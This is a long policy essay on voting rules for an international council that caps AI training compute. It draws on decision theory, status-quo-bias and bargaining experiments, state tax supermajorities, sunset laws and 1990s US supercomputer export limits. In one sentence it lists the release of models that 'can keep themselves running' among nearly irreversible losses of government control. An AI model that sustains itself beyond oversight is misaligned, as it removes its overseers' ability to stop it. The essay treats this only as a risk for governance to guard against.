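But jurors talk to one another before they vote, and a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds these features to the model and identifies conditions under which honest voting is rational and unanimity does better than any other rule. Council members would also talk, and could reconsider the question the next year. Many would probably vote as their governments told them, so differences in national interest seem a bigger worry than inferences about other members' votes.

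### Waiting while there is something to learn

The error-cost rule treats the decision as one the council can make only once. If the council can wait and learn more, it may be right to keep the cap for now, even when raising it now looks better than never raising it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, formalised this idea in 1974. A choice that can be undone has extra value, called option value, because it lets people use what they learn later.

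Suppose larger models would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years if they are safe, and would do harm worth 1,000 if they aren't. The council is 95 percent confident that they are safe. The error-cost rule requires only 91 percent, and raising the cap now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45. But if a year of research would settle whether they are safe, waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 90, or 85.5, because the council would lose a year of benefits but avoid the harm.

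Waiting is better than raising the cap immediately only if a year's research has more than a 19 percent chance of revealing the danger, assuming the danger exists. If the research had no chance of revealing it, waiting would be worth 35.5, less than raising the cap now. A council that has stopped learning therefore has no option-value reason to keep waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can adopt a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove harmful, and some sectors can't switch back if it does. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

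In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will eventually happen. If it does, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology at that point can't stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more capable technology does more damage, and because a short delay matters little when the future benefits are large. When the possible damage is small, faster progress can instead be a reason to adopt sooner.

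These numbers depend on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. Under their figures, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the chance of one from 20 percent to about 8 percent. The assumption fits a ban badly, because nobody would be training large models and the council would learn nothing about their danger from the absence of a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

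### A cautious limit that moves both ways

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by using more of it and by letting time pass. Using more is risky because nobody can reverse the increase, while waiting delays the benefits. A firm controls the technology, knows at least as much about it as the regulator, and is more willing to take risks than society.

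The policy with the best worst-case result for the regulator is a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period. The firm pays nothing extra below the cap and can't go above it. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would expand the technology itself, using only its own evidence. If the firm privately learns something alarming, it can go slower.

A hard cap protects society against what Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call "weak optimism". When a technology's harms are rare and extreme, every month without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident, so it keeps going even though a regulator with the same evidence would stop. An AI developer that points to its clean record might be in this position, which is a good reason not to let developers' own confidence raise the cap.

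However, these models don't justify a supermajority for loosening. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, the limit loosens and tightens as the regulator becomes more or less optimistic. The regulator sets the limit cautiously because mistakes are permanent, but it doesn't need a special procedure to change the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the regulator never has a reason to abandon the policy later, so no rule has to hold the regulator to it.

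That conclusion depends on a regulator that wants what society wants, and a council of governments might not. If several members have large AI companies and expect to profit from a higher cap, they have much the same incentives as the firm in the model, and a higher voting requirement could protect everyone else from them.

### Which mistakes can be undone

Barnett lists fifteen ways that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse. Four are reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and other states' refusal to accept inspections. Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's dependence on AI. The five that are almost impossible to reverse are continued algorithmic progress, new ways of building AI, the development of catastrophically dangerous models, the release of such models,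 and the release of models that can keep themselves running.

A higher cap is therefore most worrying if it might let somebody train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett adds that there may be no visible point of no return, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. A council that plans to raise the cap gradually and stop just before models become that dangerous may not know when to stop.

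Barnett's list covers only mistakes that could lead governments to lose control, and leaves out the benefits they could forgo by keeping it. Delay also does permanent harm, because raising the cap later can't reverse deaths that have already happened. If a safe model above the cap would lead to a drug that saves 50,000 people a year, a needless three-year delay would mean 150,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented.

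These deaths belong in C_T and may make it very large, but the difference that Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified remains. The council can still raise the cap after three years of needless delay, but it may have no useful choice left after someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model. Delay closes off choices only in particular circumstances, such as when a country outside the treaty uses the time to build the model first.

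Another reply to the case for waiting is to make companies pay for harm afterwards, which the economist Joshua Gans finds works better in many situations than restricting them in advance. That seems right for harms a company can pay for, but liability can't work for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or leaves nobody to sue it.

Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, warns that favouring existing policy can stop a society from learning whether a new one is better. Manski proposes trying the new policy on part of the population and adjusting as results come in. A council could similarly license a few closely monitored training runs above the cap. But a dangerous model could harm people everywhere, whereas any harm from a medical trial is usually limited to the patients in it.

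*Radical Optionality* warns that governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early and may lose the ability to govern the technology if they act too late. The first risk is a problem for supporters of one-way rules, who argue for keeping limits tight because a tight limit is easy to undo. The harder a rule makes loosening, the weaker that argument becomes.

### How a ratchet can prevent tightening

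A strict ratchet can stop the council from tightening in the first place. Suppose a proposed cut would bring a safety benefit worth 1 but has a 30 percent chance of proving needless, in which case it would cause a loss of 0.5 a year for as long as it lasted.

If the council can reverse the cut after a year, the expected loss is 0.15 (0.3 × 0.5), and a sensible member votes for it. If the cut will last ten years regardless of what anyone learns, the expected loss is 1.5, and the same member votes against it despite being just as worried about AI. The break-even duration is a little under seven years.

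The members who change their votes think a cut is probably right but aren't certain, and a proposal often needs their votes. With a ten-year lock, members will support a cut only if they see less than a 20 percent chance that it is needless. Supporters of tight limits may therefore get more cuts from a rule that makes each cut easier to reverse.

Making a cap easy to tighten can also make members more willing to loosen it. A cautious government might accept a higher cap for a year if a simple majority could lower it again, but refuse if lowering it took 11 votes. This is useful for trials of modestly larger models, but dangerous if members forget that lowering the cap doesn't delete a model somebody has already trained.

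Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study parties whose preferences change over time and whose current agreement stays in force until they agree on another, as in most treaties. These parties disagree more often than they would if the fallback didn't depend on their last decision, because each vote also affects their future bargaining positions.

Suppose the United States is usually slightly more relaxed about AI than China, and either can veto a change. One year, new evidence persuades both that the cap is a little too high. The United States might still veto a cut, because it expects to want the old cap back later and China could then refuse. In another year, China might for the same reason veto an increase that it currently favours. Dziuda and Loeper find that negotiations between sufficiently patient parties can gridlock completely, even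 when the parties' preferences are almost identical. In the model, the same incentive can also make legislators slow to react to shocks.

A temporary cut reduces this problem. If the cap automatically returns to its earlier level after a year, the United States can agree to a cut without giving China a veto over ending it. But like an emergency cut, a temporary cut can lapse while it is still needed.

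Keeping policies in force until someone changes them can also help. In 2014, Renee Bowen, Ying Chen and Hülya Eraslan modelled two parties that divide a budget between a public good and benefits for their own supporters. They compared spending that continues until someone changes the law with spending that the parties have to approve each period. In their model, continuing programmes led to more spending on the public good, and could leave both parties better off when they were patient, often alternated in power and didn't disagree too much. By analogy, governments may invest more in inspections and safety research if they don't expect the next government to abandon them.

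Also in 2014, Steven Callander and Keith Krehbiel considered laws whose effects drift while their wording stays the same. If changing a law takes a supermajority, legislators may be unable to correct the drift themselves, so they can gain by letting an agency do it. The argument fits a compute cap well, because the cap becomes looser in practice as training methods improve.

Suppose the fifteen members' preferred limits on effective compute are spread evenly, in proportional steps, from a tenth of the starting limit to ten times it. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, nine members would rather restore the original strictness than keep the looser limit, and under majority rule they can. If every change takes 11 votes, they have to wait another year for enough support. By then the cap allows nine times as much effective compute as at the start.

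Because of efficiency gains, the council will need to cut the limit regularly just to keep it as strict as it was, which is a strong argument against requiring the same supermajority to lower the limit as to raise it. A treaty could let a majority, or a technical agency, make cuts that offset measured efficiency gains, and require the supermajority for real increases. Members should also have less to fear from such cuts, because they only restore a limit the council had already accepted.

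### Protecting the voting rule

A supermajority requirement gives little protection if a simple majority can repeal it. Suppose the treaty requires 11 votes to raise the cap but only eight to amend the voting rule. Eight members could then lower the requirement to eight votes and raise the cap themselves. The clause that sets the voting requirement therefore needs at least as much protection as the cap, and so does the clause that governs amendments to that requirement.

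The United States Senate shows how such protection can fail. Under its written rules, ending debate on a change to the rules requires the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. In November 2013, without formally amending the rules, 52 senators voted to reinterpret them so that a simple majority could end debate on most nominations. A council whose majority can decide what its own voting rule means could do the same, so a treaty with a one-way rule needs some other body to settle disputes about the rule's meaning.

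A legislature entrenches a law when it makes the law hard for later legislatures to repeal. Traditionally, one legislature can't bind the next by ordinary law. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2002 that this tradition has no good justification. Legislatures already bind their successors when they borrow money, sign long contracts or build things that are hard to remove, and Posner and Vermeule saw no reason to treat an entrenched law as uniquely objectionable.

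John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport replied in 2003 that a bare majority shouldn't be able to pass a law that later majorities can't repeal. They favoured "symmetric entrenchment", in which a law that takes a supermajority to repeal must also have taken a supermajority to pass. They reasoned that a measure with such broad support is more likely to be good, and that the faction in power can't use the device to protect its own projects.

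Most one-way rules for AI would fail that test. If eight members could lower the cap to 10^23 FLOP but restoring it to 10^24 took 11, a bare majority would have bound its successors. A supporter of one-way rules could reply that all the governments accepted this procedure when they joined the treaty. That is a fair answer if they adopted the treaty by a broad vote, but it doesn't show that a particular 8–7 decision to lower the cap is wise.

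The treaty could instead require as many votes to reverse a cut as the cut received when it passed. Eight votes could then reverse a cut that passed with eight, but a cut that passed with 11 would take 11 to reverse. The council could respond quickly to new evidence, and hesitant members could support a cut without fearing that it would last ten years. But cuts with narrow support would be easy to undo during a race between countries, when the pressure to loosen is greatest.

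People disagree about entrenchment partly because they disagree about whether the drafters or their successors will judge better. The drafters may think more clearly because they aren't yet facing a rival about to overtake them, but their successors will know much more about AI. The 11-vote requirement was right for even prior odds, but if research later made safety nine times as likely as danger, nine votes would be enough. If changing the requirement also takes 11 votes, five members can keep it in force after the reason for it has gone.

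## Experiments and statistics on defaults, supermajorities and sunset clauses

A council may weigh a new cap less rationally than the formal models assume. In experiments, people give an option extra support just because it is already in place, and they bargain harder when they can block a deal. Most participants were students or online workers with little at stake, and none were choosing a limit on AI. The closest evidence from real governments comes from American tax rules and from laws with expiry dates.

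### How strongly people favour the existing option

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students chose from a plain list of investments. Others read that much of the money was already in one of them and that switching would cost almost nothing. If N is the share of people who choose an option from a plain list, the pooled results fit two simple equations:

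share when the option is already in place = 0.17 + 0.83N

share when a different option is in place = 0.83N

Two otherwise equally popular options split 59 to 41 in favour of whichever one is already in place. A change that 60 percent of people would choose from a list that doesn't show the current option gets only half the votes when the list does show it.

One question, which resembled setting a compute cap, asked students to divide scarce water between a town and nearby farmers. All the students had the same demand figures. Those who read that the last commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet gave it 153,000 on average, while those who read 300,000 gave it an average of 200,000. A difference of 200,000 acre-feet in the inherited allocation therefore changed the average choice by 47,000, just under a quarter as much. If an inherited compute cap had the same proportional effect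 on the exponent, which nobody has tested, a council that inherited a cap of 10^25 FLOP would choose one about three times as high as an identical council that inherited 10^23.

The original samples were small, often with only twenty or thirty students per version of a question. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of American online workers, 311 and 316 people, and registered their plans in advance. They found the bias in three of the four, most strongly in a question about how a highway safety commission should split its budget between safer cars and safer roads. In the first group, the odds of choosing a given split were at least 2.5 times as high when it was the current policy as when another split was. At that ratio, an option that 20 percent of people choose when it is a change would be chosen by about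 38 percent when it is the current policy.

Status quo bias mostly disappeared when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because buyers can switch colours just by telling the dealer, and they know exactly what they will get. Nobody knows exactly what a new compute cap will do, so the budget question is probably a better guide to decisions about caps.

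Real customers can show a larger effect. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity users, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. About 60 percent of those with reliable service preferred to keep their own combination of price and reliability, and under 6 percent wanted the cheaper, less reliable one. Among those with unreliable service, 58 percent preferred what they had, and under 6 percent wanted the other group's service. Some customers had presumably adapted to their service, so not all of this preference for the status quo is a mistake.

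Experiments on defaults measure how much choices depend on what people get if they do nothing. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Where the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average. The results varied widely. Forty-six showed a clear increase, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a clear decrease. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had, and people could easily see an existing cap as both.

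A default may also have little effect if it matches what most people would choose anyway. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an experiment in which 82 percent of participants agreed to donate their organs when donation was the default, 42 percent when not donating was the default, and 79 percent when they had to choose without a default. Nearly all of the difference between the two defaults therefore came from the default against donating.

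These averages don't apply directly to a council. An employee may never get round to returning a pension form, but a government is unlikely to forget an annual vote on AI. The reversion point matters to a council mainly because a minority can block the alternative.

The preference for an existing number probably carries over to some extent. Expertise does not fully protect against it, since Bostrom and Ord cite a study in which doctors' choice between surgery and radiation depended on whether they read about survival or mortality. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expect the bias to be stronger in real organisations, where people have lived with a decision and defended it in public. But they found it weaker among people with strong preferences, and a delegate with firm instructions from home may have very strong ones.

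### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for this bias and applied it to the genetic enhancement of intelligence. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase a quantity should consider whether it would also be bad to reduce it. A person who rejects both changes is claiming that the current value is about the best. Few possible values can be the best, so that person should give a reason for thinking so.

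A delegate who rejects caps of both 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP needs to explain why 10^24 is best. The council's need for caution is an argument for 10^23, and the value of AI research is an argument for 10^25, so neither is enough to justify 10^24.

Bostrom and Ord accept that it is possible to pass the test, in a passage quoted on the Alignment Forum page *Reversal test*. A defender of the 10^24 threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft could say that 10^25 is too risky because nobody knows where the danger starts, and that 10^23 is too hard to enforce against small unmonitored clusters. Together these reasons make a value in the middle plausible, but they don't show that 10^24 is better than 5 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^24. The reason for choosing 10^24 is mostly that a round number is easy to agree on. That is a respectable reason in a treaty, since every reopening of the number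 invites every state to bargain again.

The same defence gets weaker every year as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a delegate who calls 10^24 the best threshold in both 2027 and 2030 must believe that the best limit on effective compute rose 27-fold in between. Better safeguards might justify some increase, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they justified exactly that much.

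Someone willing to lower the cap to 10^23 passes the test at 10^24, because they don't claim that the current number is best. But the council would face the same question again at 10^23, and supporters of ever lower caps eventually have to say where they would stop.

### Correcting the bias or building it in

A one-way rule can do either, depending on which part of it is one-way.

If Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations held for a council of fifteen, a proposed change would get 83 percent of the support it deserved on its merits. If a treaty required 11 votes to raise the cap, 13 or 14 members (about 88 percent) would have to think the higher cap better for it to pass. A drafter who wanted the cap to rise when 11 members were convinced should therefore require only nine votes. Requiring a supermajority to loosen the cap adds a formal obstacle to members' existing bias toward the status quo.

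The bias also makes a cap that is too high harder to lower. Lowering it by simple majority takes eight votes, and getting them would take about ten members who favour the cut on its merits. Requiring only seven votes would roughly correct for this. Most one-way rules leave tightening at a simple majority, so they don't correct the bias against tightening.

A default-tightening schedule does more, because it makes the lower number the status quo. By the same equations, a scheduled cut would get half the votes even if only 40 percent of members would choose it from a list with no default. A council may want this bias towards caution, but it would protect unnecessary cuts as well as necessary ones.

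The council could avoid most of the problem by setting the cap afresh each January instead of voting on changes. Every member would write down a number, and the fifth-lowest of the fifteen would become the cap. The existing cap would have no special status in the count. The cap could be 10^25 only if at least 11 members wrote 10^25 or more, and five members could lower it. These thresholds match the requirements from the error-cost calculation in the 99-to-1 case.

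Members would also have little reason to exaggerate. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that members cannot gain by misreporting their preference under rules of this kind, as long as each has one favourite number and likes others less the further they are from it. A member who wants 10^23 but writes 10^20 either changes nothing or gets a cap lower than they wanted. The water experiment suggests that members' numbers would still drift towards last year's. The political objection to letting five members cut the cap would also remain.

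### Bargaining under majority, unanimity and veto

Experiments on groups test whether strict voting rules cause delay. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three. If a proposal failed, the money shrank by a tenth and the group tried again. In the first round, 87 percent of proposals passed under majority rule, compared with 70 percent under unanimity.

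Some of that gap arises because three people have to agree instead of two. But individual students also refused more often under unanimity. When they were offered about 30 percent of the money, roughly what theory predicts they could expect from waiting, 48 percent refused under majority rule and 64 percent under unanimity. Under majority rule, a student who refuses may be left out of the next deal, which can't happen to a student with a veto.

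Under majority rule, more than three-quarters of proposals in the later rounds gave one of the three students nothing, while under unanimity, proposals offered almost everyone at least 30 percent. A government deciding whether to join a treaty would care a great deal about this difference, since it might be the one left out.

*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules, and that unanimity caused extra delay at both group sizes. In experiments described in *Dissertation abstract: Essays on veto bargaining games*, committees with one veto player took longer to decide than committees without one.

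In all of these games, waiting only reduces the money to be divided. That fits a decision to lower an increasingly outdated cap, but it is a poor fit for a decision to raise one, because the council may learn something by waiting. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) covers games in which the sum can grow. In theory, a majority may settle too early because its members can share the money now and might be excluded later, while a group that needs unanimity waits when waiting is worthwhile. The laboratory results supported this, although groups under majority rule shared more equally than the theory predicted.

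The paper distinguishes "unjustified agreement" from "unjustified delay". In an AI treaty, raising the cap a year before the safety evidence arrives would be an unjustified agreement, and leaving it alone while improved algorithms make it three times as permissive would be an unjustified delay. Together, the experiments lend some support to a strict rule for loosening the cap and an easy rule for tightening it. They lend much less support to requiring consensus for both, as the institute's draft does.

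The fallback also changes who has power. According to a summary by the University of Nottingham, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018) ran experiments in which some people would get more than others if talks broke down. Under unanimity, those people demanded more and were offered more. Under majority rule, the others tended to leave them out. A state that is happy with the current cap is in the same position as the people with the better fallback. If changes need consensus, it can demand a lot in return for its agreement, but if they need only a majority, the rest can go ahead without it.

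Most of these games end when the group agrees, while a cap stays in force until someone changes it. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, tested lasting agreements with 96 students at the University of California, San Diego. Groups of three repeatedly divided a $2 budget, and each division stayed in force until the group agreed on another. One member of each group had a veto. That member's share gradually rose, and once it reached two-thirds of the budget, it stayed at or above that level in 97 or 98 percent of later rounds. Nunnari calls this a "ratchet effect", though no rule of the game made change harder in one direction than the other.

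Exemptions from a training ban might behave like this. Suppose the United States gets permission, with no expiry date, to train one large medical model. That permission becomes the starting point for any later deal, and the United States can veto its removal. In Nunnari's model, the veto player makes no such gains if only the other members may propose changes, although the experiment didn't test that version. The institute's draft is close to that version because its two states can only block changes to the thresholds. However, they also appoint the head of the technical body that makes those changes.

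It is hard to say how far these results apply to a council of experts. The students mostly couldn't talk to each other, played for small sums, and were dividing money, so one person's gain was another's loss. Members of an AI council would disagree partly about facts, and they would all want to avoid a catastrophe. The exact percentages almost certainly won't carry over. The finding most likely to carry over is that people with a veto hold out for more, because governments have the same simple incentive.

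People also seem to choose voting rules sensibly when they can. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups pick their own rule. The groups tended to require fewer votes when reaching a decision was expensive and a bad decision did little harm to those who had opposed it. By that logic, a duty threshold should need fewer votes to change than a ban.

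### Taxes that are easier to cut than to raise

About fifteen American states require more than a simple majority to raise some or all taxes, but let a simple majority cut them. These rules have the same structure as a treaty that makes a cap easier to lower than to raise, and several have been in force for decades.

The economist Brian Knight concluded in *Supermajority Voting Requirements for Tax Increases* (2000) that these requirements had significantly reduced taxes. Simply comparing states with and without them couldn't have shown this, because the states that adopt them differ from the rest. Suppose voters in one state dislike taxes and would keep them at 5 percent of income under any rule, while voters in another accept 7 percent. If only the first state adopts a supermajority requirement, the requirement appears to cut taxes by two points even though it had no effect. The comparison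 can also hide a real effect. Voters may adopt the requirement because their legislators keep raising taxes, and if it then brings taxes down from 9 percent to 7, a comparison with the second state would show no difference.

Knight dealt with this partly by comparing each state with itself over time. He also used differences in how hard it is to amend each state's constitution, which affect whether a state adopts a supermajority rule but might not otherwise affect its taxes. But where voters can easily amend the constitution, they can also limit taxes in other ways, so the estimated effect of the supermajority rule may include the effects of those limits.

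Later research has not settled the size of the effect, or even what happens to government as a whole. A leader who needs two-thirds of the votes has more legislators to win over, and may do it by spending money in their districts. Dongwon Lee, Thomas Borcherding and Youngho Kang examined this problem in *Public Spending and the Paradox of Supermajority Rule* (2014). Legislators can also raise money by charging fees instead of taxes. In 2010, California voters extended the state's two-thirds rule to many charges that the Legislature had been able to pass as fees by simple majority. A council that couldn't raise its cap would have similar reasons to grant exemptions or change how it counts operations.

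Oklahoma shows how a one-way rule works over a long period. Since 1992, a tax increase there has needed three-quarters of both houses or a public vote. Tax cuts need only simple majorities, and the legislature cut the top income tax rate from 6.65 percent in 2005 to 5 percent in 2016. When the state then ran short of money, a package of tax increases won 71 of the 101 votes in the House in November 2017 but failed because it needed 76. In March 2018, under the threat of a teachers' strike that went ahead anyway, a package passed with 79 votes in the House and exactly the 36 it needed in the Senate.

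Supporters of low taxes could fairly call this a success, but 70 percent of a chamber wanted to reverse course and couldn't. Legislators also kept cutting taxes although they knew how hard it would be to raise them again, which may be the more surprising part for AI. In theory, a ratchet can deter hesitant members from tightening at all. It evidently didn't deter Oklahoma's legislators, perhaps because those who voted for the cuts wanted them to last.

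### What sunset reviews have done

Jacob Gersen, a law professor, gave the standard defence of expiring laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A legislature that knows little about a new risk can pass a trial measure, watch what happens and decide again with better information. Opponents resist a temporary law less than a permanent one, which makes the first vote easier to win, but supporters have to win a second vote later. Gersen also points out that an expiry date gives the legislature more control over the agency that runs a programme, because the agency needs the legislature's approval again.

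Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which agencies closed on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. About three dozen American states had such laws within five or six years, but roughly a third of them had repealed or suspended theirs by around 1990. Reviewing the agencies took a lot of staff time, and legislatures renewed most of them. Those that closed were usually small licensing boards.

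Texas kept its sunset review system and takes it more seriously than most states do. Since 1977, the state has abolished about forty agencies and merged or transferred about fifty more. The reviews have also led to many smaller reforms, which are probably the main benefit. A deadline makes busy legislators examine something they would otherwise ignore, and compute thresholds could benefit from the same kind of review.

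But a deadline also gives power to whoever controls the legislative calendar. In 2017, the Texas Medical Board was due to expire, and hardly anyone wanted the state to stop licensing doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up the bill to renew it to force a special session on unrelated measures, including one on transgender people's use of bathrooms. The governor called the session, and the board survived. Two years later, the legislature failed to renew the board that licenses plumbers, and the governor kept it operating with emergency powers left over from Hurricane Harvey.

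A review clause without an expiry date would avoid these standoffs, but it is easier to ignore. The choice depends on whether a drafter worries more about the review being neglected or about someone using an expiry date to extract concessions.

### Two safety rules that expired

The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 prohibited making or selling certain semi-automatic guns, and magazines that held more than ten rounds, for civilian use. People could keep those they already owned. The ban passed the House by 216 votes to 214. Its ten-year sunset clause helped its sponsors win votes, and the ban might not have passed without it.

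In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal of the federal assault weapons ban to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and it failed by 90 votes to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal but did little to get one. Republican leaders in the House never allowed a vote on the renewal, though it isn't clear that it would have passed, and the ban expired that September.

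Sales of the rifles grew greatly after that. The gun industry's trade association estimated in 2022 that Americans owned more than 24 million AR-15-style and similar rifles. Researchers disagree about whether the ban reduced deaths. Charles DiMaggio and colleagues estimated in 2019 that mass-shooting deaths were 70 percent less likely while the ban was in force, but the RAND Corporation, in its review of gun research, rates the evidence on such bans as inconclusive. Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004, expected any effect on gun violence to be small, partly because many older magazines were still in circulation.

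This is close to the trial that Gersen describes. Congress passed a temporary measure and ordered a study of it. The results were ambiguous, which ends a law that has a sunset clause but would have left a permanent law in force. Evidence about an AI cap is likely to be ambiguous too, especially if the cap works and nobody trains the models it forbids.

Restoring the ban has proved harder than renewing it would have been. The House passed a new ban in 2022 by 217 votes to 213, but the Senate never voted on it, and it would have needed 60 votes there to end debate. By then, millions more people had bought the rifles and had a reason to oppose a ban. Similarly, if a cap on AI training lapsed for a few years, companies would train and sell larger models, and lawmakers writing a new cap would have to deal with those models and the companies' customers.

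The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards ended with far less disagreement. Under this programme, which began in 2007, the Department of Homeland Security made about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites assess their security, follow an approved plan and accept inspections. Congress had extended it several times, and in July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to do so again.

Just before its summer recess, the Senate tried to pass the extension by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul objected, arguing that Congress should first check whether the programme duplicated others, and the programme expired that week. The Senate's leaders could have scheduled an ordinary vote, which would very probably have passed, but they didn't think the programme was worth several days of the Senate's time.

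The department immediately lost the power to inspect sites, enforce their security plans or check workers' names against the terrorist watch list. It had been doing about 160 inspections a month, and inspectors usually found at least one security gap in more than a third of them. Companies could still ask for advice and follow their old plans voluntarily. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the programme. No major terrorist attack on an American chemical plant occurred in that time, but such attacks were already so rare that this is weak evidence that the inspections were unnecessary.

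Different fixes would have suited the two laws. The chemical programme needed only a guaranteed vote, since almost everyone in Congress supported it. A treaty could guarantee one by keeping the cap in force past its expiry date until the council has held a recorded vote on renewal. A guaranteed vote on the assault weapons ban might have produced only a recorded defeat. Protecting the ban from that would have required a different reversion point, under which it continued unless a majority repealed it. With a two-vote margin in 1994, its sponsors may not have been able to get one.

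## The record of US export limits on computing power

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the US limit on exports of fast computers, which officials set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Presidents raised it seven times between 1993 and early 2002 and never lowered it. From late 1997, a law required them to justify part of each increase to Congress and then wait before it took effect.

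MTOPS measure a machine's speed, whereas training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The old limits look very low today. A computer at the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS would take about 170,000 years to perform 10^24 operations.

### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) traces the limit to 1992, when the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer faster than 195 MTOPS. The government worried that foreign militaries would use such machines to design better weapons. But the Cold War had just ended, and computer makers wanted to sell to new markets. In 1993, the Clinton administration raised a limit it shared with Japan, the other main producer, to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested that the United States had acted alone, and raised its own limit only to 1,500. The Commerce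 Department adopted 1,500 as its general limit in 1994.

In October 1995, President Clinton announced a system that sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier held about fifty countries that officials considered risky, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian customers there could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while military customers could buy computers of up to 2,000 MTOPS.

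The export rules relied on sellers to know who their customers were. Russia soon obtained 16 IBM computers and installed them at the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. This was the only time in the record that the limits were tightened.

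After that, the limit rose much faster. Between July 1999 and January 2002, the licence level for civilian customers went from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, a 27-fold increase. Computing power at a given price was doubling about every 18 months, which would account for a threefold increase over that period.

The table gives the levels in MTOPS. From 1995 on, they are the ones for the third tier.

| Announced | Licence needed above | Notice needed above | Who pressed for the change, or the official reason |
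|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | No such rule | The Commerce Department's first definition |
| 1993–94 | 1,500 | No such rule | The Clinton administration, after the Cold War |
| October 1995 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | No such rule | Computer makers, who said they were losing sales |
| November 1997 | No change | 2,000 | A nonprofit and the House, against the administration |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | 6,500, from January 2000 | The administration: such computers were "widely available" |
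| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | 12,500, from August 2000 | The administration: rapid technological change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000, from February 2001 | The same |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000, from March 2001 | The speed that foreign buyers might reach by linking computers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000, from March 2002 | A letter from an industry coalition |

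Other countries raised their limits more slowly. In 2002, the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that coordinates export controls by consensus, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the United States could raise its own limit to 190,000, and the shared limit later rose to match. A consensus rule protects a threshold only if no member can relax it alone. Scher and colleagues' treaty draft meets that condition, unlike Wassenaar.

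### The waiting period of 1997

The notification rule began with the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a nonprofit that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons. The group's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* recounts how it asked Congress in April 1997 to require a licence for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS bound for a third-tier country. The House agreed and the Senate refused, both by large margins, and negotiators from the two chambers settled on notification. If any of five agencies objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

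Computer companies and the administration fought the provision, and Vice President Al Gore contacted members of Congress about it. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, predicted that its "absurdity" would soon become obvious as computers improved.

The compromise became part of the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998, which Clinton signed in November 1997. It let the president set a new notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold computers between the old level and the new one, every significant military use of computers at the new level, and how those uses would affect national security.

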